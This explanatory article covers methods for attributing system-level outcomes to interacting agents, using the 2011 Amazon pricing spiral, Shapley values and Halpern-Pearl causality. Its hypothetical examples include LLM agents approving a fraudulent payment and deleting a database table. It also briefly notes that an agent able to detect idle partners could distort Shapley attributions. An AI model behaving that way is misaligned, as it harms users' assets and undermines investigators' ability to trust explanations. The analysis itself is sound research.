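# Methods for explaining the system-level behavior of interacting AI agents and algorithms

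## What it means to explain an outcome that many agents produce together

Pricing programs react to rival pricing programs, trading programs respond to each other's orders, and language models hand work to other language models. Such interactions between automated systems can produce results that no designer intended and that nobody will find by reading the code of any single program. Economists, computer scientists and modellers have developed several families of methods for explaining these results. The methods rely on different evidence and are often used to answer different questions. A small case from 2011 shows most of the differences and is simple enough to work through by hand.

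### Two sellers and a book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the lab of UC Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen looked for a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* on Amazon. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen began watching the page and blogged about what he saw. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* reprints long extracts from his account.

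The two new copies belonged to established sellers, profnath and bordeebook. *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (The Register, 2011) quotes Eisen's account, in which profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The more expensive copy peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93.

Let bordeebook's price at the start of a round be *p*. Profnath then sets its price at 0.9983*p*, and bordeebook raises its own to 1.270589 × 0.9983*p*, or about 1.2684*p*. Each full round therefore adds nearly 27 percent, and after *n* rounds bordeebook's price is *p* × 1.2684ⁿ. The published prices fit this pattern. Bordeebook's copy was listed at $2,198,177.95 when Eisen's laboratory first saw it, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Two rounds from that price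 give a figure within a dollar of the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen noted soon afterwards. Ten rounds from the same price give about $23,698,697, which is about $41 above the recorded peak, a gap that rounding in the published factors is enough to explain.

Neither rule makes prices spiral by itself. Against a rival who holds at $100, profnath's rule sets a price of $99.83 and bordeebook's sets $127.06, and neither price changes after that. When each seller responds to the other, prices rise without limit if the product of the two factors exceeds 1 and fall towards zero if it is below 1. Given bordeebook's markup, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21 percent for prices to fall.

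### Agents, policies and outcomes

An *agent* here is any automated actor that observes something and acts on it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) also counts simple programs as agents, with examples ranging from a program that controls a heating system to one that drives a car. It includes people and organisations too, as is common in the field, but this discussion limits the term to automated actors to avoid confusion. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. Profnath's policy, for example, was a single multiplication. A *system-level outcome* is a result of the whole system, such as a price, a crash or a failed task, that depends on several agents' actions together.

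Many writers call such outcomes emergent. Darius and colleagues define emergent behavior as behavior of the whole that nobody can deduce or explain from the behavior of the single components, because it arises through their interaction. The word "single" matters because the definition only rules out deducing the outcome from components taken one at a time. Nobody could deduce the $23.7 million book price from profnath's rule or bordeebook's rule alone, but simple arithmetic is enough to deduce it from both rules together. An emergent outcome may therefore be fully explicable if the explanation covers the interaction as well as the parts.

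More elaborate agents make this harder. An *LLM agent* is an agent whose decisions come from a large language model. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as the reasoning engine inside a larger system of memory, tools and a loop of action and feedback. An LLM agent's policy can't be reduced to a factor that an onlooker could read off a web page. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning* (MARL) trains several agents by reward while they act in the same environment. The two sellers' programs would have been an example of MARL if they had learned their factors from each day's profits instead of starting with fixed ones. Each program would then have been adjusting to a rival that was also still changing. An *agent-based model* (ABM) is a simulation that specifies individual agents and their interactions, from which the aggregate behavior follows. A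 spreadsheet with one column for each seller would be a very small ABM.

Pricing software like the booksellers' was common within a few years. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set the prices of roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. Yet systems still tend to be tested one at a time, and either bookseller's program would have passed a test against a competitor whose price stayed fixed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation when those systems will soon interact, and warns that errors tolerable in isolation may compound in a network.

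### Four questions

Someone who asks why the book cost $23.7 million may want to know what happened, which components mattered, how they produced the outcome, or under what conditions it would happen again.

A record shows what happened only for the period it covers. Eisen's covers roughly the last ten rounds, so the earlier part of the climb has to be extrapolated. Starting from a price of about $135, the same two rules would have needed some 51 rounds, or a little over seven weeks at one round a day. But nobody seems to have been watching then, and the factors may have been different.

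Identifying which components mattered takes more than counting which ones pushed the price up. Bordeebook always set its price above profnath's, and profnath always set its price slightly below bordeebook's, so a count would attribute the whole climb to bordeebook. But the climb would have ended within a day if profnath had held its price still, so profnath's rule was just as necessary. Saying how much of the outcome belongs to each seller requires a principle of division. The best known is the Shapley value, which is a component's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the components could be added.

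The mechanism is a loop in which each program takes the other's output as its input, and the product of the factors is above 1. Describing this loop explains more than listing the components that mattered. An investigator who switched off each seller in turn could establish that both were necessary without learning that the price grew by a constant ratio.

The mechanism predicts that the climb should resume whenever both programs run, neither has a price ceiling, and nobody checks the prices. Later events partly tested this. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Four days later the price was "back up to $237.19", according to *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011). The rise is about the right size, but the old rules don't produce that price from the new starting point. They would have taken bordeebook's copy through $171.20, $217.15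 and $275.44, and profnath's through values just below those. Perhaps one seller had changed a setting, or a third listing had affected the prices. By 26 April, The Register found, profnath had dropped out and bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while a larger seller offered one in better condition for $197.67. The explanation that closely fits the first climb therefore does not fully account for the following week's prices.

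### Three strengths of causal claim

Answers to these questions also differ in how strong their causal claims are. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018).

*Association*, usually written P(*y* | *x*), is the probability of *y* among cases where one sees *x*. The booksellers' prices rose together and kept returning to the same ratio. From that ratio alone, Eisen concluded only that at least one seller was responding to the other. He needed the order of the daily changes to conclude that both were. Careful comparison can make associations more informative. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* describes a study of German petrol stations in which Assad and colleagues found that margins rose 28 percent in local duopolies once both stations had adopted pricing software,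 but found no change in local monopolies. The contrast suggests that the increase came from the interaction of the programs rather than from the software itself. However, the stations chose whether to adopt the software, and no researcher could see their pricing rules, as Eisen nearly could with the booksellers.

*Intervention* concerns what happens when someone sets an action or component to a chosen value from outside, written P(*y* | do(*x*)). The reset of 19 April comes close to an intervention. Profnath's price was set to $106.23, which did not come from its usual rule, and this led bordeebook to charge $134.97, as the factor of 1.27059 predicts. This strongly supports that half of the loop, because the factor still held after profnath's price had fallen to less than a hundred-thousandth of its earlier level. The reset does not test how profnath responds to bordeebook, because nobody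 reset bordeebook's price.

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened in this particular case if something had been different. If profnath's program had capped its price at $1,000, the price of bordeebook's copy would have stopped rising at $1,270.59 and would not have reached $23.7 million that April. Nobody can observe that outcome, so we infer it from the two pricing rules, and the inference is as reliable as the evidence that the programs followed those rules.

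The levels matter because, as *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) states, a question can be answered only with information from its own level or a higher one. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) adds that each step up requires strictly stronger assumptions or data, and that a counterfactual answer in Pearl's framework requires a fully specified causal model. If the model is incomplete, an investigator may be able to give only a range of possible answers.

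The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that the separation between the upper two levels seems unjustified, because the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. Pearl has replied that the levels differ strongly in a technical sense. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023), which reports the exchange, also questions the boundary and proposes a different hierarchy with a narrower second level.

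The dispute hardly matters for the booksellers. Their rules contain no chance, so rerunning the system with a ceiling shows what a ceiling would have done in April. LLM agents, however, usually sample their replies at random. If an investigator changes one message and reruns a failed task twenty times, the reruns show how tasks of that kind tend to go after the change. They don't show whether the original run would have succeeded, because that also depends on the original run's random draws, which the reruns do not share. The distinction is therefore worth keeping, wherever logicians end up drawing it.

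### Faithful explanations and useful ones

Two tests apply to any explanation. One is *faithfulness*, the degree to which the explanation matches what produced the outcome. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with persuasiveness, and Eisen's blog post contains a good example of each.

Eisen's account of the two factors is accurate as far as anyone can tell. It fits the prices day after day, and it fitted again after the reset. His account of the sellers' motives is less certain, because he had no evidence from either seller and offered it only as his preferred explanation. He supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than everyone else. He thought bordeebook probably had no copy and was relying on its better reputation to attract a buyer. It would then have to buy the book elsewhere, so it needed a markup to cover the cost. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which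 pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes the passage at length, which is understandable because it makes sense of an otherwise baffling rule. But a badly configured default in bordeebook's software would have produced the same prices.

A later Amazon listing shows that a single price reveals little about its cause without a record of how the price changed over time. *Book price puzzle* (Language Log, December 2022) reported a price of $33,634.25 for a book on sale elsewhere for $17.76, and suggested two possible causes, a runaway repricing program or a money-laundering scheme. The listing had changed by the next day, but that was equally consistent with both explanations.

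The other test is whether an explanation is *useful* to a person who must act. Hern observes that competent users of the software would presumably have set an upper price limit at which the program alerted a person. That advice is sound even if Eisen was wrong about the motives or slightly wrong about the factors. A complete record of every price change would be faithful but of little help to a seller deciding which setting to change. Usefulness also depends on the reader. A seller can cap the prices one program sets, whereas Amazon, which sees both listings, could look for pairs of sellers whose programs keep raising prices in response to each other.

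The usual vocabulary tends to conflate the two tests. Zhu and colleagues report that interpretability generally refers to a human's ability to understand the cause of a decision. This definition covers both whether an explanation identifies the cause and whether a person understands it, and an explanation can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, a person who reads a fluent but wrong account of why a team of agents failed may feel that they understand the failure very well.

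### Which evidence can answer which question

The booksellers' case was unusually easy to explain because Amazon published their prices, the rules were simple enough to infer, and the reset served as something like a natural experiment. Investigators of larger systems seldom have all three advantages and must work from whichever kind of evidence they can get. For an event such as the July 2026 incident, which involved some 1,200 agents, that means reconstructing what happened after the fact.

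| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Proofs about a stated model or a rule for dividing credit | Which mechanisms could produce an outcome, and under what conditions, if the model holds |
| Controlled experiment | Runs in which a researcher changes, removes or replaces an agent | Which components mattered; with enough variations, by what mechanism |
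| User study | People who read an explanation and then predict, judge or act | Whether the explanation is useful; none of the four questions directly |
| Simulation | Many runs of an agent-based model under different inputs | Under what conditions the outcome occurs in the model |
| Labelled benchmark | Records of failed tasks in which people have marked the agent and step at fault | How often a method agrees with those people about which component mattered |
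| Records | Logs of messages, actions and data | What happened, and in what order |
| Observational data | Many cases in which no researcher intervened | What happened, and which components tend to accompany the outcome |
| Case reconstruction | Several kinds of evidence about one event | What happened, and by what mechanism, often with rival accounts still standing |

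## Dividing an outcome among its contributors: the theory of Shapley values

The fly book's price climbed only while both booksellers' programs ran, so an investigator who credits each program with whatever disappears in its absence will count the full increase twice. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe the general problem in their course slides, *The Shapley Value*. If a group produces 1 when complete and 0 when anyone is missing, each member's marginal contribution is 1, but there is only 1 to divide. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a shared payoff among the players of a game. Researchers later applied it to the inputs of statistical models and then to teams of agents.

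### From coalition values to shares

The rule needs a *coalition value* *v*(*S*) for every subset *S* of the agents. This is the outcome the system would have if only the agents in *S* acted as they did and all other agents followed a *baseline*, a substitute behavior such as doing nothing.

Now let every agent start at its baseline and let the agents join one at a time. When agent *i* joins a set *S* of agents already present, the outcome changes by *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*), which is the agent's marginal contribution in that order. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of these changes over all *n*! possible orders of *n* agents. Many orders place the same agents ahead of *i*, so the average also has a shorter form:

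φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every subset *S* that excludes *i*, and the weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of three LLM agents in which a Planner proposes the steps of a data analysis, a Database agent writes the queries, and an Analyst interprets the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator gives the full team 90 points out of 100. The Analyst alone scores 12 by guessing, and the Planner and Database agent each score 0 alone. The Planner and Database agent together score 18, the Planner and Analyst 30, and the Database agent and Analyst 48.

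| Order of joining | Planner | Database agent | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, Database, Analyst | 0 | 18 | 72 |
| Planner, Analyst, Database | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Database, Planner, Analyst | 18 | 0 | 72 |
| Database, Analyst, Planner | 42 | 0 | 48 |
| Analyst, Planner, Database | 18 | 60 | 12 |
| Analyst, Database, Planner | 42 | 36 | 12 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 29 | 41 |

Each row adds up to 90, so the averages do too. If each agent were instead credited with the points lost by removing it alone from the full team, the three would get 42, 60 and 72 points, or 174 in all. Yang and colleagues point out that a Shapley value can be negative when the team does better without the agent.

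### Why these shares and no others

Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that satisfies the following four axioms. *Efficiency* means that the shares add up to the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome when every agent follows its baseline. *Symmetry* means that two agents that contribute equally to every subset of the others receive equal shares. The *null player* axiom means that an agent that never changes the outcome, whoever else is present, receives nothing. *Additivity* means that when two outcomes are added together, such as the losses in two markets, each agent's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists only three axioms because it states efficiency for any group that determines the outcome by itself, which already implies that null players receive nothing.

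The proof breaks *v* into simple pieces, and we can do the same with the 90 points in the example. Of these, 12 need only the Analyst. Another 18 appear when the Planner and Database agent are both present, 18 when the Planner joins the Analyst, and 36 when the Database agent joins the Analyst. The remaining 6 appear only with all three. The agents involved in each piece are equally necessary to it, so symmetry and efficiency split it evenly among them, and any other agent is a null player and gets nothing. Additivity lets us sum each agent's shares, so the only division that satisfies the axioms gives the Planner 9 + 9 + 2 = 20, the Database agent 9 + 18 + 2 = 29, and the Analyst 12 + 9 + 18 + 2 = 41.

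### Redundancy and joint necessity

The axioms also force a loss of information, which two small systems illustrate. In the first, one agent proposes a fraudulent payment and another approves it. The money leaves only if both act, so *v* is 1 for the pair and 0 otherwise. In the second, two agents each have permission to delete a database table, and both send the command, so *v* is 1 for the pair and for each agent alone.

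In the payment case, the agent that joins second makes the whole difference, while in the deletion case the agent that joins first does. Averaging over the two orders gives every agent in both systems 1/2. Any method that satisfies efficiency and symmetry must give the same answer, because the two agents in each system are interchangeable and the total is 1. But someone who wants to prevent a repetition needs to know which system they have, because blocking either agent would have stopped the payment, whereas saving the table would have required blocking both.

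A second number separates the cases. The *interaction* between agents A and B is

*v*(AB) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(none).

For the payment this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, and for the deletion it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A positive interaction means that the agents achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that their effects overlap.

With more than two agents, the interaction between a pair may depend on which other agents are present. The *Shapley interaction index* averages the pair's interaction over the subsets of the other agents, with weights like those in the Shapley formula. In the data-analysis team, the Database agent and Analyst have an interaction of 36 without the Planner and 42 with it, so their index is 39. The index for each of the other two pairs is 21. This averaging can also hide interactions that cancel out. Suppose three agents vote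 and any two of them can pass a harmful decision. Each pair's interaction is +1 when the third agent is absent and −1 when it is present, so every pair has an index of zero, even though the effect of each agent's vote depends on the others. An investigator who has all the coalition values should look at them before averaging.

### What an absent agent does

Every number so far depends on what we choose to have an agent do when it is "absent". The booksellers' rules show how much this choice can affect the result. In this example, both copies start at $100, and the outcome is the rise in bordeebook's price after ten rounds. With both programs running, the price reaches $1,078.11, a rise of $978.11. If bordeebook is absent, we assume its price stays at $100, so the rise is zero whatever profnath does.

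If an absent profnath also holds its price at $100, bordeebook's price stops at $127.06. The Shapley values are then $475.52 for profnath and $502.58 for bordeebook, close to an even split. If an absent profnath instead matches bordeebook's price every day without undercutting it, bordeebook's price climbs to $1,096.61, a little faster than it did with the real profnath. The Shapley values become −$9.25 for profnath and $987.36 for bordeebook. Profnath's share of the responsibility falls from nearly half to slightly below zero solely because of the changed assumption about what happens in its absence.

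Both answers are correct because they use different baselines. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) draws on social science research according to which people explain why one thing happened *rather than another*. The baseline specifies that alternative. Profnath mattered a great deal compared with a seller who never reprices, because its repricing completed the feedback loop, but it slightly slowed the price climb compared with a seller who reprices without undercutting.

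Other baselines have their own problems. If an investigator removes profnath's listing, bordeebook's program has no rival price to multiply, and the investigator can't compute *v* without finding out what the software does then. If an absent agent acts at random, *v*(*S*) becomes an average over many draws and depends on the range they are drawn from. A "safe" baseline, such as a refusal or a capped price, compares an agent's behavior with a standard of conduct. The resulting share is closer to blame, and whoever defines the safe action has a large influence on who is blamed.

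For LLM agents, Yang and colleagues propose replaying the recorded run up to the removed agent's first turn. The remaining agents then generate new messages with the random seeds held fixed, while the removed agent does nothing, follows a frozen reference model, or has its output masked. They present this framework without experiments. The three options can give different results. A silent Database agent leaves the Analyst with nothing to interpret, but a frozen model that writes passable queries could leave the score almost unchanged, which would make the real Database agent appear to have contributed little.

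### The cost of trying every coalition

Three agents form 8 coalitions, counting the empty one, and twenty form 1,048,576. For the 1,200 agents of the July 2026 incident, the number of coalitions has 362 digits. That is too many to test, so investigators estimate Shapley values by sampling random orders of the agents. For each order, they start with every agent at its baseline, switch the agents on one by one, and record how much each switch changes the outcome. They then average each agent's contributions across orders. One order takes about *n* runs of the system and yields one marginal contribution for every agent. The estimate has no systematic error, and its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. In *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*,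 Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) draw random coalitions in a similar way for MARL, but estimate each agent's contribution with a learned value function instead of rerunning the system.

Sampling works poorly when many agents each matter a little. Suppose a harm occurs only when all 1,200 agents are present. Each agent's true share is 1/1,200, or about 0.0008, but in any one order only the last agent to join makes a difference. After 100 random orders, at least 1,100 agents have an estimated share of exactly zero, and the rest have at least 0.01, which is twelve times the true share. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true share would take about 120,000 orders, or 144 million runs. LLM agents require even more runs because their behavior is random, so a single run gives only a noisy estimate of *v*(*S*).

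Some methods described as Shapley-based use a simpler calculation that needs less computation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a training method called SHARP (Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy). Its developers call estimating every agent's credit intractable, and credit a worker agent with the accuracy of the recorded run minus the accuracy of that run with the worker masked. This difference is the term of the Shapley sum in which the agent joins last. The two agents that deleted the table would each receive 0, and the two behind the payment would each receive 1. SHARP can therefore distinguish redundancy from joint necessity, which the full Shapley value cannot do, but its credits no longer add up to the outcome.

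### Variants for order, groups and chains

The plain Shapley value gives equal weight to every order of joining, including orders in which an Analyst interprets results before anyone has queried a database. *Asymmetric Shapley values* average over selected orders only, for example those in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues explain that this relaxes the symmetry axiom. Efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom still hold. If the only permitted order is Planner, Database agent, Analyst, the shares are 0, 18 and 72, as in the first row of the table. The Planner gets no credit because a plan that nobody carries out scores nothing. In the two-agent systems, the first agent to send the deletion command gets all the blame for the deletion, and the agent that approved the payment gets all the blame for the payment. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation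 that the method is sensitive to what the person doing the analysis already knows about causal order.

*Shapley Flow* assigns credit to the links of a causal graph instead of its nodes. If the Planner affects the score only through the Database agent's queries, the Planner's credit appears on the link leaving the Planner and again on the link leaving the Database agent. The shares across a cut at either place add up to the outcome, but adding the two cuts together would count the same influence twice. *Shapley Flow* also gives up symmetry between agents, since an agent's credit depends on its place in the graph as well as on *v*. Agent-specific effects apply a related idea to sequences of actions, counting only the influence that passes through a chosen agent's later decisions.

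Shapley values also depend on who counts as an agent. Suppose the fraudulent payment needs the proposer and at least one of two identical approvers, and both approve it. If we count the approvers as one agent, the proposer's share is 1/2. If we count them as two, it rises to 2/3, and each approver gets 1/6. Kumar and colleagues prove the equivalent for model inputs, where adding an exact copy of one feature changes the share of an unrelated one. The problem comes up constantly with LLM agents, because one model may play several roles. The *Owen value* lets the analyst group agents, and uses only orders in which the members of a group join consecutively. With the approvers grouped, the proposer gets 1/2 again and the approvers 1/4 each. However, this loses symmetry across groups. If the payment needed all three agents, the shares would still be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, although all three would be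 equally necessary.

When different firms own the models in a chain, an outsider may be unable to run all the coalitions. Each firm can instead compute Shapley values for its own stage and pass the credit back to its suppliers in proportion. The shares still add up, but the null-player axiom can fail. Suppose two agents each supply the number 1, where absence means 0. The first firm turns these into two signals, the sum of the two numbers (2) and a copy of the second number (1). The second firm subtracts the copy from the sum and cubes the result, which gives 1. The second agent's number cancels out, so that agent is a null player over the whole chain. But the second firm, considering only its own stage, assigns 5 to the sum and −4 to the copy. The first firm then splits the 5 evenly between the agents and assigns the −4 to the second agent, which gets −1.5 in total instead of 0.

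Ding and colleagues deliberately give up the null-player axiom. To keep training stable, they distribute half of the reward equally and half by Shapley value. An idle fourth member of the data-analysis team would therefore receive 11.25 of the 90 points. That may be sensible for training agents, but it would be wrong as an explanation of the score. The guarantees they prove also assume a *convex* game, in which an agent adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a smaller one inside it. Redundant agents break this assumption, since the second deletion command adds nothing once the first has gone through.

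### Objections from the study of single models

Most criticism of Shapley values comes from research on single models, where the "players" are input features and the outcome is a prediction. Only some of it applies unchanged to agents, because the rest depends on how features differ from agents.

Kumar and colleagues describe two ways of treating an absent feature, each with a drawback. An analyst can estimate its value from the features that are present, but then a feature with no effect on the model may still receive credit because it correlates with one that has an effect. The analyst can instead fill in values without regard to the other features, but this often creates impossible inputs. If a model's third feature is always the product of the first two, for instance, changing it alone produces inputs unlike any in the training data, and the explanation then depends partly on how the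 model handles them. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who exploited this dependence to build discriminatory models that looked fair under a popular Shapley method.

An investigator who can rerun a system of agents avoids the first problem by replacing the agent and observing the result, but the second problem remains. An Analyst that has never received an empty query result may behave strangely when it gets one, and that behavior affects *v*(*S*) as if it were evidence about the Database agent. Slack's demonstration concerned classifiers, but an agent that could detect when its partners were idle could also distort the result.

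The additivity axiom has also drawn criticism. Kumar and colleagues note that the sum of two games often has no clear meaning, and that game theorists themselves have called the axiom mathematically convenient. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, provides a good reply to this part of the objection by showing that the axioms need to hold only for games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of the one under study. He also showed that additivity can be replaced by strong positivity, the condition that an agent's share must not fall when its marginal contributions stay the same or rise. Most people would find this condition easier to accept.

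The reply does not remove the awkward consequence that Kumar and colleagues derive for products. When a model multiplies independent features that average zero, each of *d* features receives exactly 1/*d* of the prediction, whatever its own value. The same applies to agents. If two agents supply factors of 100 and 2, and an absent agent supplies 0, each gets half of the resulting 200, which is another case of joint necessity. Changing the scale and the baseline helps if the question allows it. With logarithms, and an absent agent supplying 1, the first agent gets about 87 percent. Neither division is more correct in general, so an investigator has to say which comparison the shares describe.

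A more radical criticism concerns Boolean (yes-or-no) functions, so it seems especially relevant to agents that are either present or absent. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. It proves that, for Boolean functions of any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can receive a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds cases in which a relevant feature receives a value of zero. According to *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), one cause is that the formula counts every coalition, including some that don't belong in an explanation.

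Whether this is a defect depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose one agent deletes a table and another restores it from a backup, so the table survives. The restoring agent guarantees this outcome by itself, which makes the deleting agent irrelevant in the *Refutation* sense. If absent agents do nothing, the Shapley values are +1/2 for the restoring agent and −1/2 for the deleting one. An operator would probably find the −1/2 useful. However, the theorem shows that Shapley values are a poor guide to what was sufficient for an outcome, and investigators with that question would do better to look for minimal sufficient sets directly.

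*Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes Shapley values because they can give importance to *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the quantity a model predicts but help it cancel noise in another input. This objection is much weaker when the contributors are agents. Suppose one agent reports a temperature from a drifting sensor and a second reports only the drift. The second report is unrelated to the true temperature, but removing it makes the team's corrected reading less accurate. The second agent therefore deserves credit when an investigator wants to know what would happen without it.

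The most general limit comes from *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, PNAS, 2024). It applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, properties that roughly correspond to efficiency and additivity. They prove that for moderately rich classes of models, which easily include neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves. Their experiments with trained models also gave results near random guessing.

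A model with one input shows why. Let the input follow a standard normal distribution, and compare *f*(*x*) = 2*x* with *g*(*x*) = 4*x* − 2*x*³. Both functions average zero and equal 2 at *x* = 1, so the input's Shapley value there is 2 for both. But a small increase in *x* from 1 raises *f* and lowers *g*, so a person who sees only the Shapley value cannot tell whether the output will rise or fall.

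The theorem assumes inputs that are continuous or can take more than a few values, so it does not directly cover agents that are only present or absent. For such agents, the payment and the deletion already show how different systems can produce identical shares. The theorem is relevant when the players are quantities that agents set, such as a markup or an order size. Bordeebook's share of the climb does not reveal whether a slightly lower markup would have stopped it. Linear models are an exception to the theorem. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model repeatedly near the case of interest. In a system of agents, this means changing the markup slightly and running the system again, which only someone with the programs can do.

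## Counterfactuals and responsibility in sequences of decisions

Shapley values divide an outcome among agents by comparing many hypothetical teams. After an incident, people more often ask about one action in one run, such as whether the table would still exist if the first agent had not sent its deletion command. To answer, an investigator needs a model of what would have happened instead. If the run is long, the model must include how every other agent would have reacted.

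### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* consists of variables, noise terms and equations. The *noise terms* stand for whatever the model leaves out, including chance. Each equation computes one variable from other variables and a noise term. The booksellers' rules make a small model without noise. If *P*ₜ and *B*ₜ are profnath's and bordeebook's prices on day *t*, then

*P*ₜ = 0.9983 × *B*ₜ₋₁ and *B*ₜ = 1.270589 × *P*ₜ.

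An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the rest unchanged. If we replace profnath's equation for day 5 with *P*₅ = $100, the remaining equations give bordeebook's price that day and every price after it. The equations work in one direction only, so setting *B*₅ to $200 would not change *P*₅, even though algebra lets us rearrange the second equation and compute a new value for *P*₅. The definitions below also assume that no variable affects itself through a loop. The booksellers' prices meet this assumption despite their feedback, because each day's price is a separate variable.

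Computing a counterfactual takes three steps. The investigator works out which noise values could have produced the recorded run, replaces the equation for the action in question, and uses the same noise values to recalculate everything that depends on that action. Keeping the noise the same makes the answer specific to the recorded run.

### Where the "but for" test fails

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. The test works for the fraudulent payment, which needed both agents. It fails for the deleted table because either agent's command would have deleted the table without the other, so the test implies that neither command caused the loss.

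*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard example with the same problem. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. The bottle would have shattered without her throw, yet almost everyone would call her throw, and not Billy's, the cause.

The Halpern-Pearl definition, which dates from 2001, repairs the test by applying it under a *contingency*, in which the investigator also fixes some other variables. If Billy doesn't throw, the bottle's fate depends on Suzy. But the same move with the names swapped would make Billy a cause too, so the definition has to limit which contingencies count. Halpern and Pearl changed the limits in 2005, and Halpern changed them again in 2015. His latest version is the simplest. An event is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

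1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if we hold them at the values they actually had, changing the event would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

In the actual run, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle still breaks without it, whichever facts we hold fixed.

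If the log shows that the first command removed the table and the second returned an error, the same reasoning makes the first agent's command the cause. If the log shows only that both agents sent the command and the table disappeared, the pair of commands is the cause, and each command is only part of it. For the payment, each agent's action is a cause by itself. The definition therefore separates redundancy from joint necessity, which Shapley values could not do.

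The verdict on what caused an outcome depends on which variables the investigator includes. Halpern considers a forest fire where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. If the only variables are the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match are each only part of a cause. If we add variables that record whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, each becomes a full cause. Halpern regards this as a feature, because adding the variables shows that we care about the mechanism. Two investigators can therefore read the same log and reach different verdicts without either making a mistake.

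The definitions still give awkward results in some cases, such as when two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 definition, only the first company is a cause. Under the earlier versions, the second company's status depends on whether the first *could* have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms. Halpern notes that the law would typically count the second company as a contributing cause, and he admits that he has no convincing argument that any definition is the right one. Checking the definition is also NP-complete even for a single event, so no known method is fast for every large model.

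### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this yes-or-no verdict into a number. They define an event's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

The main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, any one of the six could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one more switch could change the result, so *k* is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. The table compares these degrees with the Shapley values, where an "absent" voter votes for the other candidate.

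| Case | Degree of responsibility of each contributor | Shapley value of each contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Payment that needs both agents | 1 | 1/2 |
| Deletion that either agent could cause | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 6–5 vote (each majority voter) | 1 | 1/6 |
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 | 1/11 |

Degrees of responsibility don't sum to a fixed total. The six majority voters' degrees total 6, and the eleven unanimous voters' degrees total less than 2. An agent's degree measures how close it came to being decisive, so engineers can also use it to measure redundancy. As Chockler and Halpern point out, if each of three components has a degree of 1/3 for keeping a system running, the system can survive the loss of any two. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites evidence that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

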